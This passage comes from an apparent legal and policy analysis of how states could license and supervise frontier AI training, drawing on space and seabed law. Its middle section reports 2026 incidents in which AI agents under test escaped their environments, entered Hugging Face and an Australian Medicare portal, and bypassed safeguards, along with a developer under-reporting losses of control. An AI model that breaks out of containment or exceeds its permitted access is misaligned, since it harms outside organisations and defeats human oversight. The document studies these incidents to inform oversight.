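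Influence over the customer may be the weakest part of the proposal. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Such a provider would be reporting on a company whose success it profits from. For developers that own their data centres, the host state would have to do the checking itself.

### Data centres in orbit

The test case would be simpler if the developer moved its chips into orbit, because there would be no host state and Article VI would apply directly. If an American company operated the satellites, the United States would have to authorize and supervise them, and it would also have jurisdiction as the state of registry.

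On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's request to launch up to a million satellites as data centres, a project called Starmind. SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035 and all of them by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). It expects to launch the first satellites as early as 2028 (CBS News, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*). The Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, lists nine companies with such plans, five of them American, but the FCC has approved only SpaceX's.

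New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite will have up to 250 kilowatts of peak power. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, that could power about 167 chips, so a run on 100,000 chips would need roughly 600 satellites. That is a tiny part of the planned constellation, but the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and SpaceX's satellites will probably fly too far apart to share work efficiently.

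The tests so far have been much smaller. The start-up Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. A SpaceX rocket launched a Google prototype with four of the company's own AI chips on 1 October 2026 (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026), and by the end of the month it had run a language model. It can run a model for only 15 minutes at a time before heat becomes a problem, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that in ground tests radiation errors mattered little when a chip was running a finished model but were more of a problem in training. Orbital data centres are therefore more likely to run models than to train them for some years, and a licence limited to training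 would not cover running them.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would apply, but it would require little that bears on AI because the treaty's rules do not address how a company tests a model. General international law also applies in space, but it has no safety standard for training runs either. The United States, through the FCC, authorized SpaceX's data center satellites without examining the models that will run on them. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) describes objections over risks including collisions, failed disposal of old satellites and casualties. The FCC considered even effects on the environment and astronomy to be outside its jurisdiction.

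Renting satellites would bring back the problem of having several states involved. If an Emirati developer trained a model on American satellites, the United States would supervise the spacecraft, but it isn't clear which state would have to supervise the training. Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, consider a related case where a company in one state writes AI software that operates another state's spacecraft. They argue that Article VI can be read as making the developer's state responsible, and that this state is generally in the best position to supervise the software's development. Their second argument applies equally well to training on the ground.

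### A lead state and its helpers

A workable rule would make one state the lead, and give it the power to grant, refuse or withdraw the licence. This would be the state where the people who direct the training run work, even if they use a subsidiary or rented chips elsewhere. In the test case that is the United States, with or without the Emirati subsidiary. The other states would have narrower duties, matched to what each can see and stop:

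- The UAE, as host state, forbids large runs that have no licence, admits the lead state's inspectors, and cuts the power if the lead state asks or if it finds undeclared work.
- Ireland makes the cloud company check its customers, keep records and suspend accounts.
- Norway requires secure storage of the weights and reports any theft.
- Countries where the developer sells the model refuse unlicensed models and report harm to the lead state.

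States could agree on a different lead state for a particular run, as they do when registering a jointly launched satellite. They should publish the agreement, because other states could neither check nor enforce a secret one. ITLOS objected to supervision by private contract partly for the same reasons.

Requiring full licences from both the United States and the UAE would add a second review, but the UAE would need a staff of specialists for every developer that rented chips there. Under the lead-state rule, the UAE only needs to check that a valid licence exists and that the equipment matches the declaration.

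The rule is weakest when a developer makes decisions in more than one country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California, so Britain and the United States could both claim to be the lead state for Gemini, or both decline the role. A developer could also move a few executives to a country whose regulator it preferred. The treaty could presume that the lead is the state where the parent company has its headquarters and let other states challenge this with evidence, but someone would have to settle the challenge before the run began.

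The lead state also changes when a company in another country modifies the model. If a company in Brazil downloads published weights and trains them further, Brazil becomes the lead state for the altered version, even though most of that version's abilities came from the original run. Brazil would need the first licensing state's records to judge the altered version, but that state would not hand them over if it considered them a military secret.

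For other countries, the main drawback is that the United States and China would issue nearly all the licences. A host state could refuse to supply chips or power, but it would need access to the developer's records to insist on safer training. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, its developers would have no lead state among the members, and the host state would have to take that role. The UAE, for example, would then have to judge the safety of American models itself. If it refused a licence, the United States could respond by withholding the next shipment of chips.

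## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about home-state supervision

In the summer of 2026, AI models that American companies were still testing got into other organizations' computer systems, including an Australian government agency's. The United States was the developers' home state and, under the lead-state rule, would also have been their licensing state. The incidents show what a home state could require at the time and where a duty like the one in Article VI might have changed the outcome. They can't show how well such a duty works, because the United States had no treaty duty to authorize or supervise the developers.

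### What the US government could require

On 2 June 2026, about two weeks before the Australian incident, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, federal agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

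All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, still describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to make the protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

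A mandatory version of the framework would be a form of authorization, but only for release. Developers can ask the government about a model still under development, but the access period comes just before the model's planned release to partners, and much of the testing happens before that period. The agencies had until 1 August to set up the framework, so it may not have existed when the first incidents occurred.

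Ten days after the order, the government told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Mythos was Anthropic's most advanced model, and Fable was a version with extra safeguards for public use. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It had seen the method used only to find minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

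IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that the government let selected American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

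For 18 days the government treated Fable like a product with a suspended licence, although no law required the model to have one. This amounted to authorization in practice, but only for two models and only after release. Other countries could not have relied on it, because the government published no standard for a model to meet and was not obliged to review the next one.

An export control also has a different purpose from Article VI. It keeps foreigners from using an American model, while a licensing treaty would protect them from what the model does. On 18 June, while Anthropic's two models were switched off, an unreleased OpenAI model entered the Australian system. No federal AI rule had required anyone to review it first.

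Both developers objected to how informally the government had acted. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners, and OpenAI replied that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

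The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came after the incidents. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, so all five American companies in the count of nine developers have joined. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out the accord's four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
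2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the rest.

The reports go to the company's directors, and the accord gives the government no power to act on them. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord therefore leaves the companies to supervise themselves, with no state authorization.

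However, a treaty would benefit from including the accord's undertaking by companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". The space treaty has no comparable rule, and an AI treaty would need one before a state could be held responsible for breaches.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups and AI companies, among others. A month later, the Justice Department made public its own task force, which coordinates the department's AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), this task force concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations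 and others who break the law. An agent that breaks into a website during its developer's test does not fit that description well.

### State, European and Chinese rules

Congress has not passed a licensing law for frontier models, but some American states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law is a light form of continuing supervision, and it usefully covers some of what happens before release. But most of its definition of a critical incident requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an incident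 in which a model reads files on a statistics server would probably not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, too late for any of these incidents. State laws may also not last. The law firm Pillsbury (2026), in its account of the June order, noted a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some of them.

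The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test models and order their withdrawal. Together, these powers amount to continuing supervision of models sold in Europe. But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The EU is also not the home state of any of the nine developers, and supervises them because they sell models there.

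China's rules come closest to authorization. Under interim measures from 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, it needs the regulator's acceptance before launching. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal testing either.

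| Measure | Stage it covers | Authorization | Continuing supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June | Shortly before release | No, because it is voluntary | No |
| US export directive, June | After release | In practice, for two models | No |
| White House accord, September | Training and deployment | No | Only by the companies themselves |
| California's law | Release and some internal use | No | Yes, through reports |
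| New York's law, from 2027 | Mainly release | No | Yes, through reports |
| EU AI Act | Models on the European market | No | Yes, with power to test and withdraw |
| China's filing rules | Public launch | Yes | Yes, for public services |

None of these measures required a developer to get permission before testing an unreleased model in June 2026.

### The Medicare portal, from June to September

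The most detailed account of the Australian case comes from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them by date. The incident happened early on 19 June in Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

**On 18 June,** OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model as an agent, using software tools to research medical spending by itself. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, rated the impact as low.

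An Article VI duty would have required the United States to authorize the activity before this date. Even the narrow reading of "internal use" in the model clause covers tests before release. Officials could have authorized a whole programme of tests on condition that agents accessed only approved websites. A licence that covered only the training run and set no conditions on evaluation would have made no difference.

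Suppose the treaty also contained the accord's promise about access to other people's systems. On the traditional reading of Article VI, the United States would have been responsible as soon as the agent entered the portal, even though neither government knew. On a due diligence reading, its responsibility would depend on the precautions it had required. Whether the United States broke any general duty of care that exists without such a treaty is a separate question.

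For 54 days from 18 June, apparently nobody knew about the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 11 August, during a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says the review followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July.

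Under continuing supervision, officials would have had to find something the developer had missed. They would not have found it by reading quarterly reports, or by relying on the company's alarms if none went off. The United States could have required better alarms. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian legislators that the company now monitored models in real time during tests and that unintended contact with the internet triggered an alarm. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring enabled OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. If a supervising state had required such monitoring in the spring, it might have shortened the 54 days to a few hours, though officials would have had to foresee the need for it.

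**11 August to 10 September.** OpenAI then knew about the intrusion for another 29 days before telling Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The delay was nearly twice the 16 days before the Seabed Authority heard about the *Hidden Gem*'s spill. In both cases, the operator decided when it had enough information to report.

Article VI alone would not have fixed this, because it sets no deadline for reporting an incident. The United States would have had to write one into OpenAI's licence and then tell Australia. A home state might also delay the warning, either to protect one of its leading companies or to learn more about the model before anyone else did. An AI treaty should therefore require the developer to report to its licensing state within a few days, and give that state its own deadline for warning the affected country.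 California's 15-day deadline would have halved the delay if the incident had been reportable, though the report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento.

OpenAI notified Services Australia by emailing an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They began checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

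A message from Washington would probably have reached ministers sooner. Australian technicians would still have had to check the claim, and that checking took up some of the nine days.

| Period, in Australian dates | Length | Who knew about the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and a growing number of Australian officials |

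A treaty that only required prompt notice could have shortened the last 38 days of the delay but not the first 54, when there was nothing yet to report. To shorten that first period, the licensing state would have had to set conditions on how the company monitored its agents.

The correspondence also shows that Australian officials dealt directly with OpenAI over the incident. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff saw news reports that OpenAI was disclosing six other security incidents overseas, and worried that it might disclose the Medicare breach as well. The information security chief at Services Australia said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without Australia's consent. Australia's signals intelligence agency arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. Information Age's account of these days mentions no contact with the US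 government.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). A head of government was complaining to a company about an intrusion into his own government's systems, the kind of arrangement that the Soviet jurists who explained Article VI wanted to prevent in space. Albanese had good reason to call Altman, because AI has no similar article.

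### Hugging Face and the other incidents

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability left their test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that the agents had seen five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

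A treaty limited to harm to other countries might not have covered this case, because both companies were American. But the case led OpenAI to review its records and find the intrusion in Australia. A supervising state would therefore need reports of domestic incidents too, since the same weakness in testing can harm people both at home and abroad.

Better monitoring does not guarantee a quick response. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. The company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No government office could reliably act faster. The practical remedy is a licence condition requiring the system to stop automatically, with inspectors testing this in advance.

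Other developers have had problems like OpenAI's. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models left evaluation environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company said it was spending over $500,000 a day on its review, which used about 7,000 chips to search 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, a year of review would cost more than $180 million, which exceeds the roughly $130 million suggested earlier for supervising all nine developers for a year. Officials would therefore have to rely on the company's own review and check samples of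 it.

In all of these incidents, the models were in testing or training and caused harm before any release. This is good evidence against a licence that applies only to release, since a few clear cases are enough to show that such a licence leaves a gap. It also strengthens the case for including internal use in any treaty, although internal use is hard to observe.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often such incidents happen, or at which companies. Nearly all the detail comes from OpenAI, which searched its records after a public embarrassment, and a company that searches harder will find more. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusion into an Australian government site. That is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic, but no outsider has repeated the search. These disclosures also come from American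 companies, and the four Chinese developers' silence is not evidence that their agents behave better.

The incidents also cannot show that supervision would have prevented them, because no state was authorizing or closely supervising these tests. The known damage was modest. A licensing system that kept agents out of statistics portals might still fail against a model that deliberately hid its actions or caused harm faster than people could respond.

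### Inquiries, a lawsuit and a channel to China

Australia could investigate what had happened on its own servers, but it had to ask OpenAI what had happened inside the company. A Senate committee invited Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a hearing. Altman declined to appear at a separate parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and sent Kwon, who apologized. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

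The government set up a task force, began reviewing its own computer systems and considered whether the intrusion had broken Australian law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome a reporting rule because it had been trying to "come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". A reporting law could require companies that do business in Australia to report sooner, but it would not settle who would pay Australia for any damage.

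In the United States, the investigations began after the harm had occurred. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it doesn't license AI training or testing.

A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) that the company had "released" an experimental model in July, but the model was still being tested. A legislature that took "released" literally might regulate release and miss the testing stage, when the incident happened.

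California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest, suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the complaint's two main claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. The complaint's examples include the Australian websites.

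Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

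According to the complaint in the lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and some of the cases may have been trivial. Still, a supervisor would want to know it, and California could get it because it had legal power over the company. Another country would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

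The financial penalties may matter little. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, less than a day's spending on OpenAI's review and less than half of Swarm's penalty. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. California is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and an order to change how the company tests its models. If a court issued that order and enforced it over time, it would provide a kind of continuing supervision, but only of one company.

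California already had unusual influence over OpenAI. When Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The agreement did not prevent the incidents, but it may help Bonta show what the company had promised.

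Under international law, the acts of a U.S. state such as California count as acts of the United States. If a treaty required continuing supervision, the United States could therefore cite the lawsuit as part of its compliance. But the lawsuit came five months after the agent entered the Medicare portal, and a treaty partner could fairly reply that punishing a company afterwards does not show that anyone was supervising it during the tests.

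After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents, along with a continuing dialogue on AI. The two countries are the home states of all nine developers, so a working channel could carry warnings about any of them. But Australia and other affected countries would still need a way to receive those warnings, and the channel does not require either government to license or inspect a company. The governments can also share only what they know, and in August no federal AI rule required OpenAI to tell the US government about the Medicare portal.

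## Whether states would compete by offering lax oversight

A treaty could require every state to license and supervise its developers but leave each government free to do so laxly. A government might choose lax oversight to give its own companies a lead or to attract companies from stricter countries, and other governments might then loosen their rules to keep up. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn of this "race to the bottom" in *International Governance of Civilian AI* and propose a way to prevent it. How likely the race is depends on what governments gain from lax oversight and whether anyone penalizes them for it.

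### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to supervise their own developers strictly or laxly, and neither knows what the other will do. The scores below are invented, but they reflect a common view of the incentives. If both are strict, accidents are rare and neither falls behind, so each scores 3. If both are lax, accidents are more frequent and neither gains a lead, so each scores 2. If only one is lax, its companies pull ahead and it scores 4, while the strict state loses business, is still exposed to its rival's accidents, and scores 1.

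A state scores higher by being lax whether its rival is strict (4 rather than 3) or lax (2 rather than 1). Both states therefore choose to be lax and score 2, although each would score 3 if both were strict, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the outcome, depending on who imposes it. In the table, A's score comes first, and the penalty is assumed to lower a lax state's score by 2.

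| Choices | No penalty | A strict state penalizes a lax rival | An outside bloc penalizes every lax state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A lax, B strict | 4, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| A strict, B lax | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Both lax | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

When only the rival can impose the penalty, a state that expects its rival to be strict should also be strict, since that earns it 3 instead of 2. If it expects its rival to be lax, it should be lax too, because the rival won't punish it and laxity earns 2 instead of 1. Both outcomes are stable once established. If a state puts the chance of a strict rival at *q*, strictness earns it 1 + 2*q* on average and laxity earns 2, so strictness is better only if *q* is above one half. Each government therefore mainly needs reasons to believe that the other will be strict.

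When an outside bloc penalizes every lax state, each state does better by being strict whatever its rival does (a payoff of 3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so neither has to trust the other.

These results depend heavily on the size of the penalty. Laxity gains a state 1 in the original game, so any penalty above 1 is enough to deter it. But a government that believed a lead in AI would decide the next war might score that lead at 6 instead of 4, and the penalty would then have to exceed 3. The bloc must also notice the laxity. If it does so with probability *p*, a penalty of 2 has an expected value of 2*p*, which exceeds the original gain of 1 only if *p* is above one half. Anyone can read a weak law, but it is harder to detect that officials aren't enforcing a strong one, especially when the work happens inside a developer's offices.

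The game also leaves out the harm a penalty does to the country that imposes it. In practice, a country that bans a useful product hurts its own customers, so a rival may doubt that it will go through with the ban.

But each state in the game chooses only once, while real governments choose again every year. Repetition can keep both states strict without any outside bloc. Suppose each state stays strict until the other is lax, and is then lax permanently. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, its later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which at least equals the initial gain when *d* is one half or more. Most governments are probably that patient, but a government that expects a single year's lead in AI to be permanent has no reason to be.

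Finally, both governments have to prefer being strict together to being lax together. A government that considers the rules useless does not face the dilemma, so the treaty would only be a burden to it.

### Ships and a seabed miner

Shipping is the best-known case of companies choosing their regulator. An owner can register a ship in a country where it does no other business, and that country earns fees for little work. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, and ITLOS had such flags in mind when it warned against sponsorship of convenience on the seabed. But ships have to enter ports, where the authorities act as the outside bloc in the game. Since the 1980s, port authorities have cooperated in inspecting foreign ships, detaining unsafe ones and publishing each flag's record. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have done well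 in the European inspection scheme for years, partly because a bad record delays their customers' ships in port.

The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of Nauru's contractor NORI, is a more recent and closer case. In March 2025 it announced that an American subsidiary had begun applying for mining permits under the US seabed law of 1980. The next day, the Seabed Authority's Secretary-General told its Council of her "deep concern" (Carvalho 2025, *Announcement by The Metals Company*).

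The company said it was leaving because the Authority had no rules for commercial extraction, according to *The Metals Company to apply for deep sea exploration license*. It believed the American law offered "the greatest probability" of getting a permit in good time (North American Mining, *The Metals Company seeks permits for deep-sea exploration*, 2025). Its impatience was understandable, because the Authority had been drafting the rules since 2014. Mongabay reported that the Authority's Council again failed to finish them in July 2026.

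Changing the licensing state took little more than paperwork. The 1980 law allows permits only for American citizens and companies, but The Metals Company already owned an American subsidiary, which it renamed The Metals Company USA in January 2025. The company still plans to use the *Hidden Gem*, the ship NORI used in its 2022 test. Other miners have followed, including an American company with a Canadian parent that was incorporated in May 2025 and has applied to NOAA, the US ocean agency.

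Nauru did not oppose The Metals Company's plan to mine under American law. RNZ's *Nauru could earn millions after backing US deep sea mining pathway* (2025) describes an agreement of 29 May 2025 under which the company will pay Nauru if that mining goes ahead. Duncan Currie, the lawyer for the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, put the payments at $265 million initially and up to $515 million, plus an option to buy shares in the company at a favourable price. The public version of the agreement omits what Nauru would receive if the company mined through the Authority instead. Currie thinks it would be a fraction of that amount, but nobody outside the deal can check. Nauru, which was supposed to keep its contractor within the treaty, now stands to profit if the contractor's parent company bypasses the treaty.

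The company has also kept its place in the international system. NORI sued the Authority in June 2026 to stop it from cancelling the contract (TerraDaily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*). In July the International Seabed Authority (2026) extended the contract by five years. Governments on the Council stressed that the extension was "not a sign of approval" of the company's conduct, according to Oceanographic. The Authority is still investigating possible breaches, according to its statement in Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*. The Metals Company nevertheless presented the court's July orders as a victory, since they require the Authority to treat the contractors fairly (*TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal*, 2026).

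In the United States, The Metals Company USA is closer to a permit but does not have one. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains that a rule of January 2026 lets companies apply for exploration and extraction together. The company did so, and enlarged the area it wants to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of the enlarged area overlaps with areas covered by its sister companies' contracts with the Authority.

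Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported in November that NOAA would decide on The Metals Company's permit application by mid-December. The company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) says that NOAA will decide by then whether to certify the application, meaning whether the company has the money and skill for the work and its plan meets the law's requirements. An environmental review follows certification. The company expects to have the permit before it commissions its offshore collection system, planned for the last quarter of 2027.

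The main thing the United States offered the company was an answer within a year or two, and lax oversight alone does not explain the company's choice. NOAA delayed the certification decision by about six weeks to read more than 1,600 public comments. American law also allows outsiders to sue, which campaigners cannot do before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Two conservation groups sued in September over NOAA's certification of a separate exploration application, alleging that the agency had withheld the studies behind it (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). NOAA's administrator says that the agency sets "the global standard" for deep-sea mining, according to Fish Focus, but that description is too favorable because the permit system ignores the Authority's rules.

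If an AI licensing body took twelve years to write its rules, it would lose developers in the same way, even to a country with a demanding review.

Other countries could still stop the American-licensed miners. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, a post on an Arctic University of Norway blog, points out that the applicants own little of the technology they need. The *Hidden Gem* sails under Malta's flag, and its operator, Allseas, is Swiss and Dutch. Another applicant named four suitable ships, all registered in the Bahamas, the Cook Islands or New Zealand. All these states are parties to the Convention on the Law of the Sea and could forbid their companies and ships to take part, which would penalize the defector as the bloc in the game does. The post argues that they have a duty to do so, but most parties have not begun to pass the necessary laws.

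### What governments and AI developers have done

Governments say openly that they don't want to slow their own AI companies. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and replaced it with a policy that puts competitiveness first. In September 2026, while leading AI executives were urging caution, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported. The European Union has also passed an amending law that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

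The European delay is weaker evidence of a race to loosen oversight than it looks. It applies to high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and was partly due to late technical standards. The powers that matter for frontier developers are the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule in August 2026. The amending law that introduced the delay also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

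Some governments have added rules in the meantime. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires risk management and human oversight for systems that affect safety, though much depends on regulations still to come. New York requires large developers to register from November 2026, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026). Although voluntary, the White House accord commits all five American frontier developers to outside audits.

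Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), by the law student Aryan Sharma, finds that national AI rules are moving apart. The EU sorts AI uses by risk, China controls content in advance, and the United States deregulates. Sharma thinks companies could exploit the differences by operating from a permissive country and reaching stricter ones through intermediaries, but gives no example of a developer that has done so. If governments were mainly competing to offer lax oversight, their rules would probably be converging on the lightest version.

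However, governments agree on the rule that matters most here, since none requires a licence for a training run. Fear of rivals may explain this, but so may doubt about the danger or a wish for growth. The reason matters for a treaty, because an assurance that China will be strict could persuade an American official who fears falling behind, but not one who thinks the rules are pointless.

Sharma's remedy is mutual recognition, under which a company that complies with one country's rules counts as complying with similar rules elsewhere. This would save companies money, but it would also encourage them to pick the most lenient of the recognized systems. Mutual recognition therefore needs a common minimum standard and someone to check that each country applies it.

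Frontier developers are also much harder to move than a ship's registration or a mining subsidiary. None of the nine seems to have changed its home state to escape regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco nearly a year after California's transparency law took effect, though that law is light enough to give them little reason to leave. A developer that left would have to persuade its researchers to move, and most of them could easily find work at a competitor that stayed. It would also need hundreds of megawatts of spare power in its new country, or it would have to keep training at its old sites, where governments could impose their own conditions. Moving would not help it in its large export markets, because the EU applies its rules to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

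Data centres are more mobile than headquarters, since a developer in California can rent chips in Abu Dhabi. A country competing for such sites might promise not to ask what the tenants are training. Under the lead-state rule, that promise would matter less, because the licence would follow the people who direct the training. If the treaty assigned licensing by place of incorporation instead, a developer could apply through a subsidiary, as The Metals Company did.

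For AI regulators, companies moving to lax countries are a smaller worry than the developers' two home states, the United States and China, each refusing to tighten its rules first. The two countries can compete this way even if no company moves.

### Certifying states instead of companies

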